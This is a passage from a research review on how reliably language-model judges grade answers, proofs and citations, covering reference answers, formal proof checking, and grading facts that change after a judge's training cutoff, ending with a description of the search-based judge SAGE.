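Overall, the models judged answers about as well as they solved problems, which fits the intuition behind the benchmark. But all four models were better at judging maths than at solving it, and worse at judging code than at writing it.

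This doesn't settle whether checking an answer is generally easier than producing one, because JudgeBench keeps only questions on which GPT-4o was inconsistent and pairs each right response with a wrong one from the same model. Scores also depend heavily on which model wrote the responses. When Tan and colleagues built 270 new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Similar average scores for solving and judging also don't show that a model misjudges the same questions it fails to solve.

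### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested that directly in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions, such as how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts, with full worked answers. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and three people graded each answer. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict, had five of the same models judge the rest, and split the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

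The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders (κ) when it had to choose between a right and a wrong answer.

| GPT-4o's own answer | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

The other judges show the same pattern. On questions it had got wrong, Phi 4, a smaller model, did slightly worse than chance without a reference (κ of −0.08) but reached a κ of 0.75 with a human-written one.

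The difficulty of grading answers to hard questions probably explains little of the lost agreement, even though the questions a model gets wrong tend to be hard. The answers and human labels are the same across each row, and a correct reference restored most of the agreement, as the last column shows. Giving a judge its own answer lowered it, because a judge that is wrong about a question then marks other answers against its mistake.

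A model can write the reference answer, provided the answer is right. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, κ across all five judges was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers after people had checked them. It was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a reference that the researchers had edited to be wrong. Using unchecked references is risky. MT-Bench came with 40 references written by GPT-4 for its maths and reasoning questions, and 15 of them were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

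All the judges in that study date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer models can answer more questions, so this problem should arise less often, but many questions will still cause it. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices. A program had computed the correct answers from 45,441 experimental records. Six systems built on a small Qwen3 model produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right.

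When the prompt included the correct answer and a rule for rounding errors, Opus 5.5 accepted 0.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 2.3% of the right ones. When it saw only the question and the answer being judged, it accepted 11.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 30.7% of the right ones. Wrong answers were four times as common as right ones, so nearly four in ten of the answers it accepted in this second condition were wrong. Adding passages from the literature hardly changed its κ, because a median over hundreds of papers can't be worked out from eight passages.

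Without the answer key, Opus 5.5's errors were concentrated among the answers that sounded most authoritative. One of the six systems could query the database of records and was by far the best, with 52.6% of its answers correct. Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that relied on text. Its judgments were close to chance on comparisons between materials and trends over time (κ of at most 0.09). With the key, κ rose to 0.90 and 0.92.

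No human expert could have graded these answers from the text alone either, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model understands physics. It does show that a more capable judge can't make up for missing data. In the same study, Qwen3 14B did much worse without the key. It accepted 45.7% of the wrong answers and gave first place to a system that had no access to the literature and got only 4.2% of its answers right.

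### Grading proofs

A strong judge should have a better chance of assessing a proof correctly, because a proof contains its own evidence. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared judges with experts on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs for 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had marked each proof from 0 to 7, and Grayzel counted 6 or 7 as a pass. The judges saw a correct solution alongside each proof.

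Grayzel reports precision (the share of accepted proofs that deserved to pass) and related measures. Those figures imply the following error rates.

| Judge | Proofs graded | Failing proofs accepted | Passing proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 17% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 200 | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000 | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,000 | 18% | 11% |
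| Gemma-4-31B | 1,000 | 28% | 5% |
| The three open models, all agreeing to pass | 1,000 | 7% | 22% |

The open models in the last four rows cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much to run as the models in the first two. On the 200 proofs that every judge graded, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS agreed with the experts about as often as Opus 4.7 did. When the prompt includes a correct solution, using an expensive judge seems to improve pass-or-fail decisions only a little. Grayzel notes that another study, which gave judges no reference solutions, found cheap judges about 10% less accurate than the best ones.

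Some of the failing proofs that the judges accepted were nearly right. The prompt allowed only marks of 0, 1, 6 and 7, so a judge that would have given 4 had to choose between 1 and 6. All three open models passed 45 proofs that the experts had failed, but the experts had given 32 of those a 4 or 5. Only the other 13, about 2% of all failing proofs, were further from passing.

Experts still do better than language models when marking on a finer scale. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They drew a target mark at random for each proof, then chose errors that would reduce it to that mark under the marking scheme. Two experts independently marked the 48 resulting proofs from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within a point of each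 other 85% of the time, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. None of the 20 models in the study matched this level of agreement, although 48 proofs are too few to measure a small gap.

Wrongly accepting a proof does more harm when correct proofs are rare. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 judged 48 attempts at the two hardest problems from that olympiad. Every attempt contained a critical error, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Its accuracy was therefore 85%, even though it would have been useless for finding a correct proof among those it accepted. Neither including a correct solution in the prompt nor taking a majority vote over five judgments fixed this. A reference solution helps less with proofs than with calculations because a valid proof can take a different route, and a wrong one can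 follow the reference closely until the step that fails.

Research mathematics seems to be at least as hard to judge. For *LemmaBench* (2026), expert mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs of recent research results that a judge had accepted. They confirmed between 67% and 83%, depending on which model had written the proofs.

### Proofs that a program can check

A proof assistant such as Lean, Coq or Isabelle removes the need for these verdicts. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the system's axioms, whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

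A proof assistant's kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, so a careless translation can turn a hard theorem into an easy or irrelevant one. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof, and confirm that the proof doesn't rest on added assumptions. A person can do this, and a language-model judge that helps has a smaller task than checking the whole proof, though it can still make mistakes.

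Formal tools also don't yet cover all of research mathematics, as Grayzel points out, so people and models still have to grade many proofs written in ordinary language. Formal checking doesn't help with partial credit either, because it rejects a proof with one small gap just as it rejects a worthless one.

### Invented support and invented faults

Judges can also hallucinate, which means stating something false or unsupported as if it were established. A judge may invent support for a wrong answer or a fault in a right one. It may also reach the correct verdict for a wrong reason, or accept a citation when the cited passage doesn't support the claim. Error rates alone rarely show whether a judge failed in one of these ways or simply overlooked something.

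When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges the deliberately wrong references, the judges sometimes invented support for an answer. Almost any answer should have failed, but the judges passed some. In a few cases the judge correctly identified the reference as wrong and overruled it. More often its reasoning contained an error, such as a false claim that the answer matched the reference.

One question in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, asked for a proof of a false statement in abstract algebra. Some models made up mathematics to reach the required conclusion. Human graders gave those attempts zero, but the language-model judges rewarded them. GPT-5's seven acceptances out of 48 mean that it invented support at most seven times in that test, since it may have passed some wrong proofs by missing the error.

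Another faulty problem in *QEDBENCH*, about connecting all the points in a network with the lowest total weight, required a proof that two conditions were equivalent, although one doesn't imply the other. Several strong models correctly responded with a counterexample, but the judges marked them down for not following instructions.

Rates for invented faults are easiest to find in citation checking, where the judge decides whether a reference is real and accurate. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a set of 2,526 references. Some are genuine, and others have an invented title, swapped authors, the wrong conference or one of 11 other faults. The table shows how six models did from memory on the main public part of the set.

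| Model | Faulty references caught | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |

The last column shows the genuine references that the model wrongly called faulty. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 references are faulty. Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 158 genuine ones, so about nine in ten of its flags would be false. The rates are also unstable. Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of the genuine references in May 2026 and 15.4% of the same ones in September, and rewording the prompt changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

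*GhostCite* (2026) reports even worse results for 13 models, which averaged 38% accuracy on 50 valid and 50 invalid references. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56% by calling almost every reference fabricated, including 88% of the valid ones.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Most evaluations count a correct verdict as a success, so they can miss errors in the judge's reasoning. *QEDBENCH* gives an example from the network problem, where Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview gave one of the counterexamples 0.9 out of 1, though it deserved full marks. The judge's comment called the answer's insight "superior to the flawed problem statement" but deducted a tenth because a proof was probably expected. A pass-or-fail evaluation would not have recorded this deduction as an error.

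No reliable overall rate exists for this kind of mistake. The survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) explains that a single score can't provide one because it doesn't show whether a correct result rested on unsupported reasoning or where the error occurred in a wrong one.

Comparing marks can also mislead. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 proofs on which the three open models and the experts had disagreed. On 15 of them, it agreed with the experts that the proof should fail, but its marks differed from theirs by an average of 2.9 points. Grayzel takes this as sharp disagreement about partial credit. However, GPT-5.5 had the same prompt as the other judges, which allowed no marks between 1 and 6, so it couldn't have given a 4 even if it had judged the proof exactly as the expert did.

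Planted errors offer a better test. Ospanov and colleagues know which error they planted in each proof, so an evaluator could count a rejection as correct only if the judge names that error. A judge that rejected the proof because of a harmless step would get no credit.

### Citations that do not support the claim

A reference can be genuine and still not support the sentence that cites it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, collected 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. Each claim was supported by the decision, contradicted by it, or not found in it. The best models classified up to 97% correctly, but models still marked some unsupported claims as supported even when they had the decision's full text. Models had more trouble detecting missing support than contradiction, presumably because no sentence in the decision shows that support is missing.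 *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes a likely cause, which is that leading models accepted legal citations because the topic matched, even though the cited case didn't establish the point.

Older citation judges vary so much that their verdicts are hard to compare. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 208 human-labelled scientific claims. AttrScore, a small model trained for the task, accepted 90% of supported claims but also 46% of unsupported ones. GPT-4o accepted only 8% of unsupported claims but rejected more than half of the supported ones.

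Goo and colleagues then ran all five judges on the same answers from AI literature-review systems. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending only on the judge. The judges also disagreed about which citations were unsupported. Among the three compared for overlap in the citations they flagged, agreement was 0.27 to 0.30. If two judges had each flagged 100 citations, they would have had only 27 to 30 in common. A published rate of unsupported citations therefore means little unless it is reported with the judge's name and that judge's error rates on human-labelled claims.

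### What an explanation shows

A reader can check the claims that a judge's explanation makes about an answer. When Han and colleagues let Opus 5.5 see the database queries behind some answers, it pointed out that one query had computed a mean where the question asked for a median. Anyone who reads the query can confirm the error, so the objection is sound regardless of how the judge arrived at it.

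The same explanation is poor evidence of how the judge reached its verdict. A language model writes its output in order, so reasons written after the verdict can't have influenced it. Reasons written before the verdict can influence it, but they may leave out what influenced it most.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes judges that had to decide whether a cited document was still in force, using its text and a publisher's record of replacements. With a correct record, they did nearly as well as a program that looked up the answer. When the researchers removed some documents' entries from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations among those documents than they had from the texts alone. Their explanations usually didn't mention the conflict between text and record, and gave little sign that the missing entry had changed the verdict.

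Evaluators can find out more directly what a verdict depends on by changing the input. If a judge rejects a proof, citing a particular step, an evaluator can correct that step and run the judge again. A second rejection that cites a new fault may be legitimate, since a proof can have several errors. But if the corrected proof is known to be sound, the judge is either reporting faults that don't exist or rejecting the proof for a reason missing from its explanation.

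## Judging answers that change over time

The correct answers to some questions change over time, whereas a correct proof stays correct. For decades, the answer to "Which country has the most people?" was China, but India overtook it in 2023, according to United Nations estimates. If a judge's training data stop before 2023, they contain the old answer many times and the new one only as a forecast.

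The argument against using such a judge for time-sensitive answers has three premises:

1. To verify a current answer, a judge needs access to the present fact.
2. Without search, its only access is parametric knowledge.
3. Parametric knowledge ends at the cutoff.

If all three hold, a judge without search can't verify a current answer. But each has exceptions.

The first premise applies more to accepting an answer than to rejecting one. If the question is which country has the most people, a judge can safely reject "Iceland" without recent population figures, because no country grows from 400,000 people to more than a billion in a few years. But it would need recent figures to choose between China and India.

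The second premise is false whenever the prompt contains the fact. A reference answer of "India" is enough for the judge to grade a response, if it relies on the reference rather than its training.

The third premise is only roughly right. Training data can include news of changes still to come. For example, the UN published its forecast about India in 2022, and parliaments often pass laws months before they take effect. A model can also miss changes made shortly before its training ended, because text about them is scarce next to decades of text stating the old fact. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance, law, software or platform policy had reversed. They asked 12 models about the medical cases without giving them any documents. All 12 were nearly perfect on reversals that predated their training by years. On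 reversals from around the end of training or later, accuracy fell to 61% for Qwen2.5 7B, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5, though those questions may also have been harder.

Without search or a reference answer, a language-model judge can't detect whether a fact has changed since its training, so it usually grades as if nothing has changed. This works for most facts, but the errors it causes favour outdated systems. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the answers to 20 of them have changed since the judge's training cutoff. A system that gives the answers that were correct at the cutoff is now right on 80 questions, but the judge marks all 100 correct. A system that searches and gets every question right scores only 80, so the judge ranks it below the outdated system.

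What can go wrong depends on the reference, if there is one:

| Reference in the prompt | Judge's parametric knowledge | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| None | China | Accepts "China" and rejects "India" |
| India (current) | China | Rejects "India" although it matches the reference |
| China (expired) | India | Rejects "India" because it contradicts the reference |

Current models know about India, so the example stands for any fact that changed after a particular judge's cutoff.

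### No reference

There is little direct evidence on this case. In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) had four older models judge short factual answers with and without references. One set of questions, HotpotQA, requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. People marked 54% of GPT-3.5's answers to these questions as correct, while the judges accepted 52% to 54% with references and 82% to 86% without them. On a set of trivia questions, removing the references barely changed the acceptance rates.

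These judges would probably have accepted "China", but they might also have accepted "India". The test shows that they are lenient towards plausible answers in general. It doesn't include FreshQA, the obvious dataset for finding an effect of time, whose maintainers recheck its 600 questions every week.

Other evidence is indirect. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to answer 452 FreshQA questions themselves. GPT-4o's answer disagreed with the reference on 200 questions and GPT-5's on 115. Some of these disagreements will be differences of wording or interpretation, since GPT-5 also disagreed with about a third of the references in an older set of Google queries. But as described earlier, a judge without a reference grades much less reliably on questions it gets wrong itself.

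A judge could avoid the problem by abstaining when a question concerns something after its cutoff, but Badshah and Sajjad's judges had to answer true or false. Models that answer questions seldom abstain even when they can. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 115 questions about German statutes that had changed after 1 November 2024 and put them to two models with earlier cutoffs. The prompt gave the models a fixed sentence to return if they lacked the information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned it 22 times and GPT-5.1 never did.

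GPT-5.1 reached a fully correct outcome on 40% of the questions, but its legal reasoning was never fully correct. Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get about half of those right. Answering from an outdated law can do worse than guessing because the amendment often reverses the outcome. Judges might abstain more readily than GPT-5.1 did, since they only have to detect the date, but this has not been tested.

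### A current reference that contradicts the judge's training

Badshah and Sajjad did use FreshQA in another test, where the judges saw the reference answers. Five judges graded answers from five models to 300 questions. The researchers measured the judges' agreement with people by macro F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right and wrong answers and has a maximum of 1. Scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.84 on FreshQA and from 0.90 to 0.99 on HotpotQA. In one case, a judge accepted 1 January 2023 as the date of the latest game between two American football teams, although the reference gave 24 November 2024. The judge stated that the answer matched the information provided.

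Badshah and Sajjad write that judges consistently accept wrong answers to time-sensitive questions, but their totals don't support this. People accepted 82% of Mistral 7B's answers on FreshQA, while two of the judges, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3, accepted only about 60%. The human figure is also strange, because it implies that a small model without search did far better on a test built around changing facts than on ordinary Google queries, where people accepted 46% of its answers. The low F1 scores may therefore reflect problems with the human labels as much as problems with the judges.

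Lee and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They took questions from four sets: Natural Questions (the Google queries mentioned above), SciQ (school science), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and FreshQA. They replaced each reference with a wrong one, and wrote one answer that matched the original and another that matched the replacement, which gives four pairings of reference and answer per question. In the running example, the original reference would be China and the replacement India. The judge should accept an answer only if it matches the reference in the prompt.

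The table shows how often three of the 13 judges gave the right verdict on Natural Questions when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

| Reference | Answer | Right verdict | GPT-4o | Qwen3 4B, reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Accept | 94.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Original | Replacement | Reject | 98.5% | 96.4% | 97.1% |
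| Replacement | Original | Reject | 91.7% | 70.7% | 92.6% |
| Replacement | Replacement | Accept | 26.8% | 96.2% | 98.7% |

When the reference answer was replaced with one that contradicted the original fact, GPT-4o rejected nearly three-quarters of the answers that matched the replacement. Qwen3 4B, a small model that reasons before giving its verdict, accepted almost all of these, but it also accepted 29% of the answers that matched the original fact. If the reference were changed to "India", a judge like GPT-4o would tend to reject both "India" and the original answer, while one like Qwen3 4B would sometimes accept both.

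Lee and colleagues subtract a judge's accuracy with the replaced references from its accuracy with the original ones. The next table gives this loss in percentage points. The replacements are random in every column except the last, where GPT-5 wrote plausible but wrong ones.

| Judge | Natural Questions | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
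| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Random replacements can be absurd. For example, one made Bing Russell, an American actor, Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. Real changes usually produce believable answers, so the last column, which uses plausible replacements, is a better guide to what happens when a fact is updated. The losses there are much smaller, but GPT-4o still rejected a fifth of the FreshQA answers that matched the reference.

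The loss seems to occur because the replacement reference conflicts with what the judge learned in training. It nearly disappeared when Lee and colleagues chose questions that a judge answered differently from the original reference and used the judge's own answer as the replacement. Losses were larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one.

FreshQA labels its questions by how often their answers change. Losses were smallest for fast-changing facts and larger for facts that never change, and settled science produced the largest losses for almost every judge. This is probably because training data repeat settled facts more consistently, which makes the judge's associations stronger and harder to override. Losses should therefore be smaller on questions about last week's football results than on the question of which country has the most people, because "China"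 was the right answer for so long that it would have looked like a settled fact.

In *BLINDTOCHANGE*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) asked AI agents with web search for recommendations that a recent event had made outdated. The agents were usually worse at noticing that a person had died than that someone had left office. Phukan and colleagues suggest that the agents check officeholders more often because offices change hands routinely. Judges may also have the most trouble with facts that hold for a long time and then change.

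Lee and colleagues tried changing the judge's prompt only with GPT-4o, and the results were mixed. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference cut the FreshQA loss from 32.8 to 21.5 points with random replacements, and from 8.4 to 7.4 with plausible ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the loss with plausible replacements to 2.1 points but raised it to 35.0 with random ones. On SciQ, it raised the loss with random replacements from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and every explanation relied on outside knowledge. In one case, GPT-4o marked "Bing Russell" wrong because, it said, the correct answer should have been Shere Khan. Asking for reasoning probably helps with ordinary updates, where the new answer is believable.

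### Whether stronger models follow the reference

Lee and colleagues conclude that making a judge larger doesn't fix the problem. Their data support this for models that don't reason before judging. Without reasoning, Qwen3 30B lost more accuracy than Qwen3 4B on all four sets with random replacements. But with reasoning switched on, the larger model lost much less than the smaller one (13.8 points against 40.0 on SciQ), and GPT-5, which also reasons before judging, never lost as many as three points. The conclusion therefore doesn't extend to reasoning models, although only one pair of them was compared by size.

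By contrast, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, suggest that using the strongest models as judges may make this bias worse. They tested GPT-4o as a judge on 50 free-text answers based on passages that could contradict its knowledge. Its κ with human annotators was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. In one example, the passage claimed that people can treat a toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether home treatment is possible, and the reference answer was "Yes". Because the advice was dangerous, GPT-4o failed an answer that repeated the passage. With only 50 examples, the judge's κ has a standard error of nearly 0.1, so the gap between GPT-4o and the annotators is weak evidence.

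The remark about stronger models rests on GPT-5.2, which Sun and colleagues tested only at answering multiple-choice questions. In one task, the model had to ignore a passage and answer from memory. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% when the passage agreed with its knowledge to 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. Sun and colleagues cite this drop as a warning about judges, but it shows the model following the passage too closely, and a judge that did the same would follow the reference.

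Another of their tasks does support the warning. When GPT-5.2 had to rely on the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its knowledge than if the passage agreed with it. But in a direct test of judging, GPT-5's performance barely dropped when it graded answers against absurd references. On current evidence, a strong reasoning model will usually apply a reference that contradicts its training, at least when the answer is short and the task is only to compare it with the reference.

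### Recent facts that judges graded well

Three of these studies used judges on questions about recent changes and compared the verdicts with human judgments. All three report good agreement, and all three supplied the new fact in the prompt.

Prior and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash Preview grade answers to 312 questions about German law, including 115 about recent amendments. In one question about an amendment, a tenant objects by email to a landlord's notice in February 2025. The law required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since then. The judge was shown an answer, checked by legal experts, that explained the rule in force on the date of the email. One expert scored 192 model answers on the same four criteria as the judge. The expert and the judge agreed closely on questions about recent amendments (κ = 0.821), but less closely on questions that required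 an older version of the law (κ = 0.696).

The cutoff in this study applies to the models that answered the questions. The judge is newer and may have learned about some of the amendments in training. Either way, it only had to compare each answer with a worked solution, so the κ of 0.821 doesn't show that it could have graded the tenant's case without one.

The judge in BlindToChange had an even simpler task. Its prompt stated the change, for example that the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March 2026. Without that information, the judge would have had little chance of recognising most of the changes, which date from February to June 2026. If an agent recommended veteran computer scientists to write a foreword, the judge only had to check whether the list treated Hoare as available, not whether the other recommendations were good. One of the researchers labelled four samples of 200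 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the verdicts matched the labels on 197 to 200 responses in each sample.

Ahmed and colleagues gave their judge both the current answer and the superseded one, and had it label each response as current, superseded or unclear. Two people independently labelled 200 responses and agreed on 76% of them, and a third settled the rest. The judge matched 92.5% of the final labels. Seeing both answers, rather than only the new one, lets the judge separate outdated responses from those that are wrong in some other way. With the population question, it could tell a system that still answers "China" from one that answers "Brazil", and a developer would fix those two faults differently.

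### An expired reference

A judge that follows references faithfully will also follow one that has gone out of date. SelfAware, a question set released in 2023, still gives China as the most populous country. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, use this example to introduce a study of five popular benchmarks. They picked out the time-sensitive questions, searched for the current answers, and compared those with the benchmarks' references and with answers from eight models. They define three measures, each a share of the time-sensitive questions:

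- **Dataset drift score:** how often the reference differs from the current answer.
- **Evaluation misleading rate:** how often a model gives the current answer and the reference contradicts it. A model that answers "India" when the reference is "China" adds to this rate.
- **Temporal alignment gap:** how often the model's answer matches the current fact, minus how often it matches the reference.

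When the reference is still current, an answer matches both the reference and the current facts, or neither, so only expired references affect the gap. The gap therefore equals the misleading rate minus the share of questions on which the benchmark marks an outdated answer correct. A gap near zero can mean that the references are up to date, or that the benchmark marks current answers like "India" wrong about as often as it marks outdated answers like "China" correct.

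| Benchmark | Released | Expired by 19 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% |

The misleading rate ranged from 8% to 24%. The gap was positive in 70% of the comparisons, so most of the models agreed with current facts more often than with the benchmarks' answers.

The drift scores are probably too high. The current answers came from an automated pipeline that searched Wikipedia first and then the wider web. Annotators reviewed 105 of its answers and found that 89.5% accurately reflected the evidence it had retrieved, but the review didn't test whether that evidence was correct or current. If a tenth of the pipeline's answers were wrong and each error made a valid reference answer look expired, about nine of the 24 points for Natural Questions would come from pipeline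 errors rather than from answers that had changed.

BoolQ's drift score of 64% is the hardest to believe. It would mean that nearly two-thirds of the answers had flipped since 2019. BoolQ's questions have yes/no answers, so even random guesses would differ from the references only about half the time.

The misleading rates have a similar problem. By definition they can't exceed the drift score, but on Natural Questions GPT-4o-mini's rate is 24.06% and the drift score is 24.19%. To get that rate, it would have to give the current answer to nearly every question with an expired reference, which is unlikely for a small model from July 2024. A likelier explanation is that GPT-4o-mini also extracted the "current" answers from the search results, so the comparison partly measures its agreement with itself. Jiang and colleagues instead attribute its high rates to newer models being more up to date.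 Their study is good evidence that old references need checking, but its percentages are rough.

GPT-4o's tendency to grade from what it learned in training rather than from the reference made it a poor judge in the swapped-reference experiment, but it could help when a reference has expired. If its training data included India's move to first place, it might pass "India" despite the old reference. Models that follow the reference more closely offer less protection. In a test by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 83 medical questions without documents, then changed 74 of those answers to wrong ones after being given an outdated document. The test didn't involve grading, but a judge that followed an expired reference in the same way would mark "India" wrong. Developers who switch to a stronger judge therefore have more reason to keep their references current.

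### Dating and renewing the answers

FreshQA's maintainers recheck the answers to the same questions by hand every week and publish dated versions, so researchers can name the one they used (Lee and colleagues used the version of 18 August 2025). FreshQA also defines two grading standards. The relaxed standard requires only the main answer to be correct, while the strict one requires every claim in the response to be true and current. A response that correctly names India but adds an old population figure would pass the relaxed standard and fail the strict one.

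Phukan and colleagues describe other benchmarks that are kept current in different ways. RealTimeQA replaces its questions every week with new ones from news quizzes instead of updating the old ones. LiveNewsBench does something similar every quarter with questions generated from news articles. PAT-Questions builds its questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and updates the answers by rerunning the original database queries. DailyQA uses Wikipedia's revision logs to update its answers every day. BlindToChange also draws on Wikidata, which records when people die or leave office, and can add new events in the same way.

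Updating answers automatically saves labour, but the answers can only be as current as their source. If nobody has edited the Wikidata entry, rerunning the query returns the old fact with a new date. When people check answers weekly, they can miss a change that happens the day after a check. Answers based on records of amendments can also be out of date if an entry is missing.

A reference that is correct today can be wrong for grading an older answer. If a system answered "China" in 2021, a developer who grades the saved response against today's reference will mark an answer that was correct at the time as an error. Prior and colleagues include a German legal case from March 2017 in which a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver without asking an available judge. The order was unlawful then but would have been lawful after the law changed in August 2017. A grader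 needs the reference that applied on the date in the question, or on the date of the response if the question asks about the present.

A date beside the reference may not be enough for a model to make that choice. In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues showed models an old recommendation and changed only the date on which they had to apply it, so that it was valid in one version and superseded in the other. Changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt stated when the recommendation had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. These models were answering questions, but the same wording would be easy to use in a judge's prompt. For example, the reference could be "China until 2023, India since then" instead of "India, checked in July 2025", which doesn't show when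 the answer changed.

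## Giving the judge search results, documents and records

If no one has written a dated reference answer, a developer can connect the judge to a search engine, or put documents or a record of changes in its prompt, so that it relies less on what it learned in training. The judge can then grade answers about events after its training cutoff, but it may also grade them against an outdated page or a record that lacks the latest entry.

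### How SAGE works

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025), in *SAGE*, built a judge that searches the web before grading a short factual answer. One of their examples asks when a pitcher last threw a perfect game in baseball, meaning a game in which no opposing batter reaches base. The answer under review is 15 August 2012, the date of Félix Hernández's perfect game. SAGE grades it as follows:

1. **Query.** The model writes a search query from the question alone, so the answer under review can't steer the first search. Here the query is "last perfect game in MLB history".
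2. **Search.** A search engine returns up to three results, each with a title, a web address and a short extract.
3. **Summary.** The model condenses the results. They show that Domingo Germán threw a perfect game on 28 June 2023.
4. **Reflection.** The model notes whether the summary supports the answer, contradicts it or leaves the question open, and what is still missing. It then writes a new query ("perfect game baseball MLB after 2012") and repeats the search, for three rounds in all.
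5. **Verdict.** The model reads all the summaries and reflections and marks the answer true or false. Here it marks it false, because 2012 is out of date.

With GPT-4o-mini, this takes ten model calls and about 26 seconds per answer, and costs less than half a cent. A plain judge takes under two seconds.

Badshah and colleagues tested SAGE on 300 questions from FreshQA, the set of changing facts described earlier. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered the questions, and each judged all three sets of answers. GPT-4 supplied the labels by comparing the answers with FreshQA's references. The table gives the range across the three judges.

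| Answers from | Accepted by GPT-4 with references | Accepted without search | Accepted with SAGE | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 39–74% | 34–43% | 51–83% | 79–91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 65–81% | 47–57% | 54–68% | 76–81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54% | 65–82% | 49–61% | 64–65% | 73–76% |

(The paper's appendix describes the acceptance rates as accuracy, but its main table gives different accuracies for the same verdicts.)

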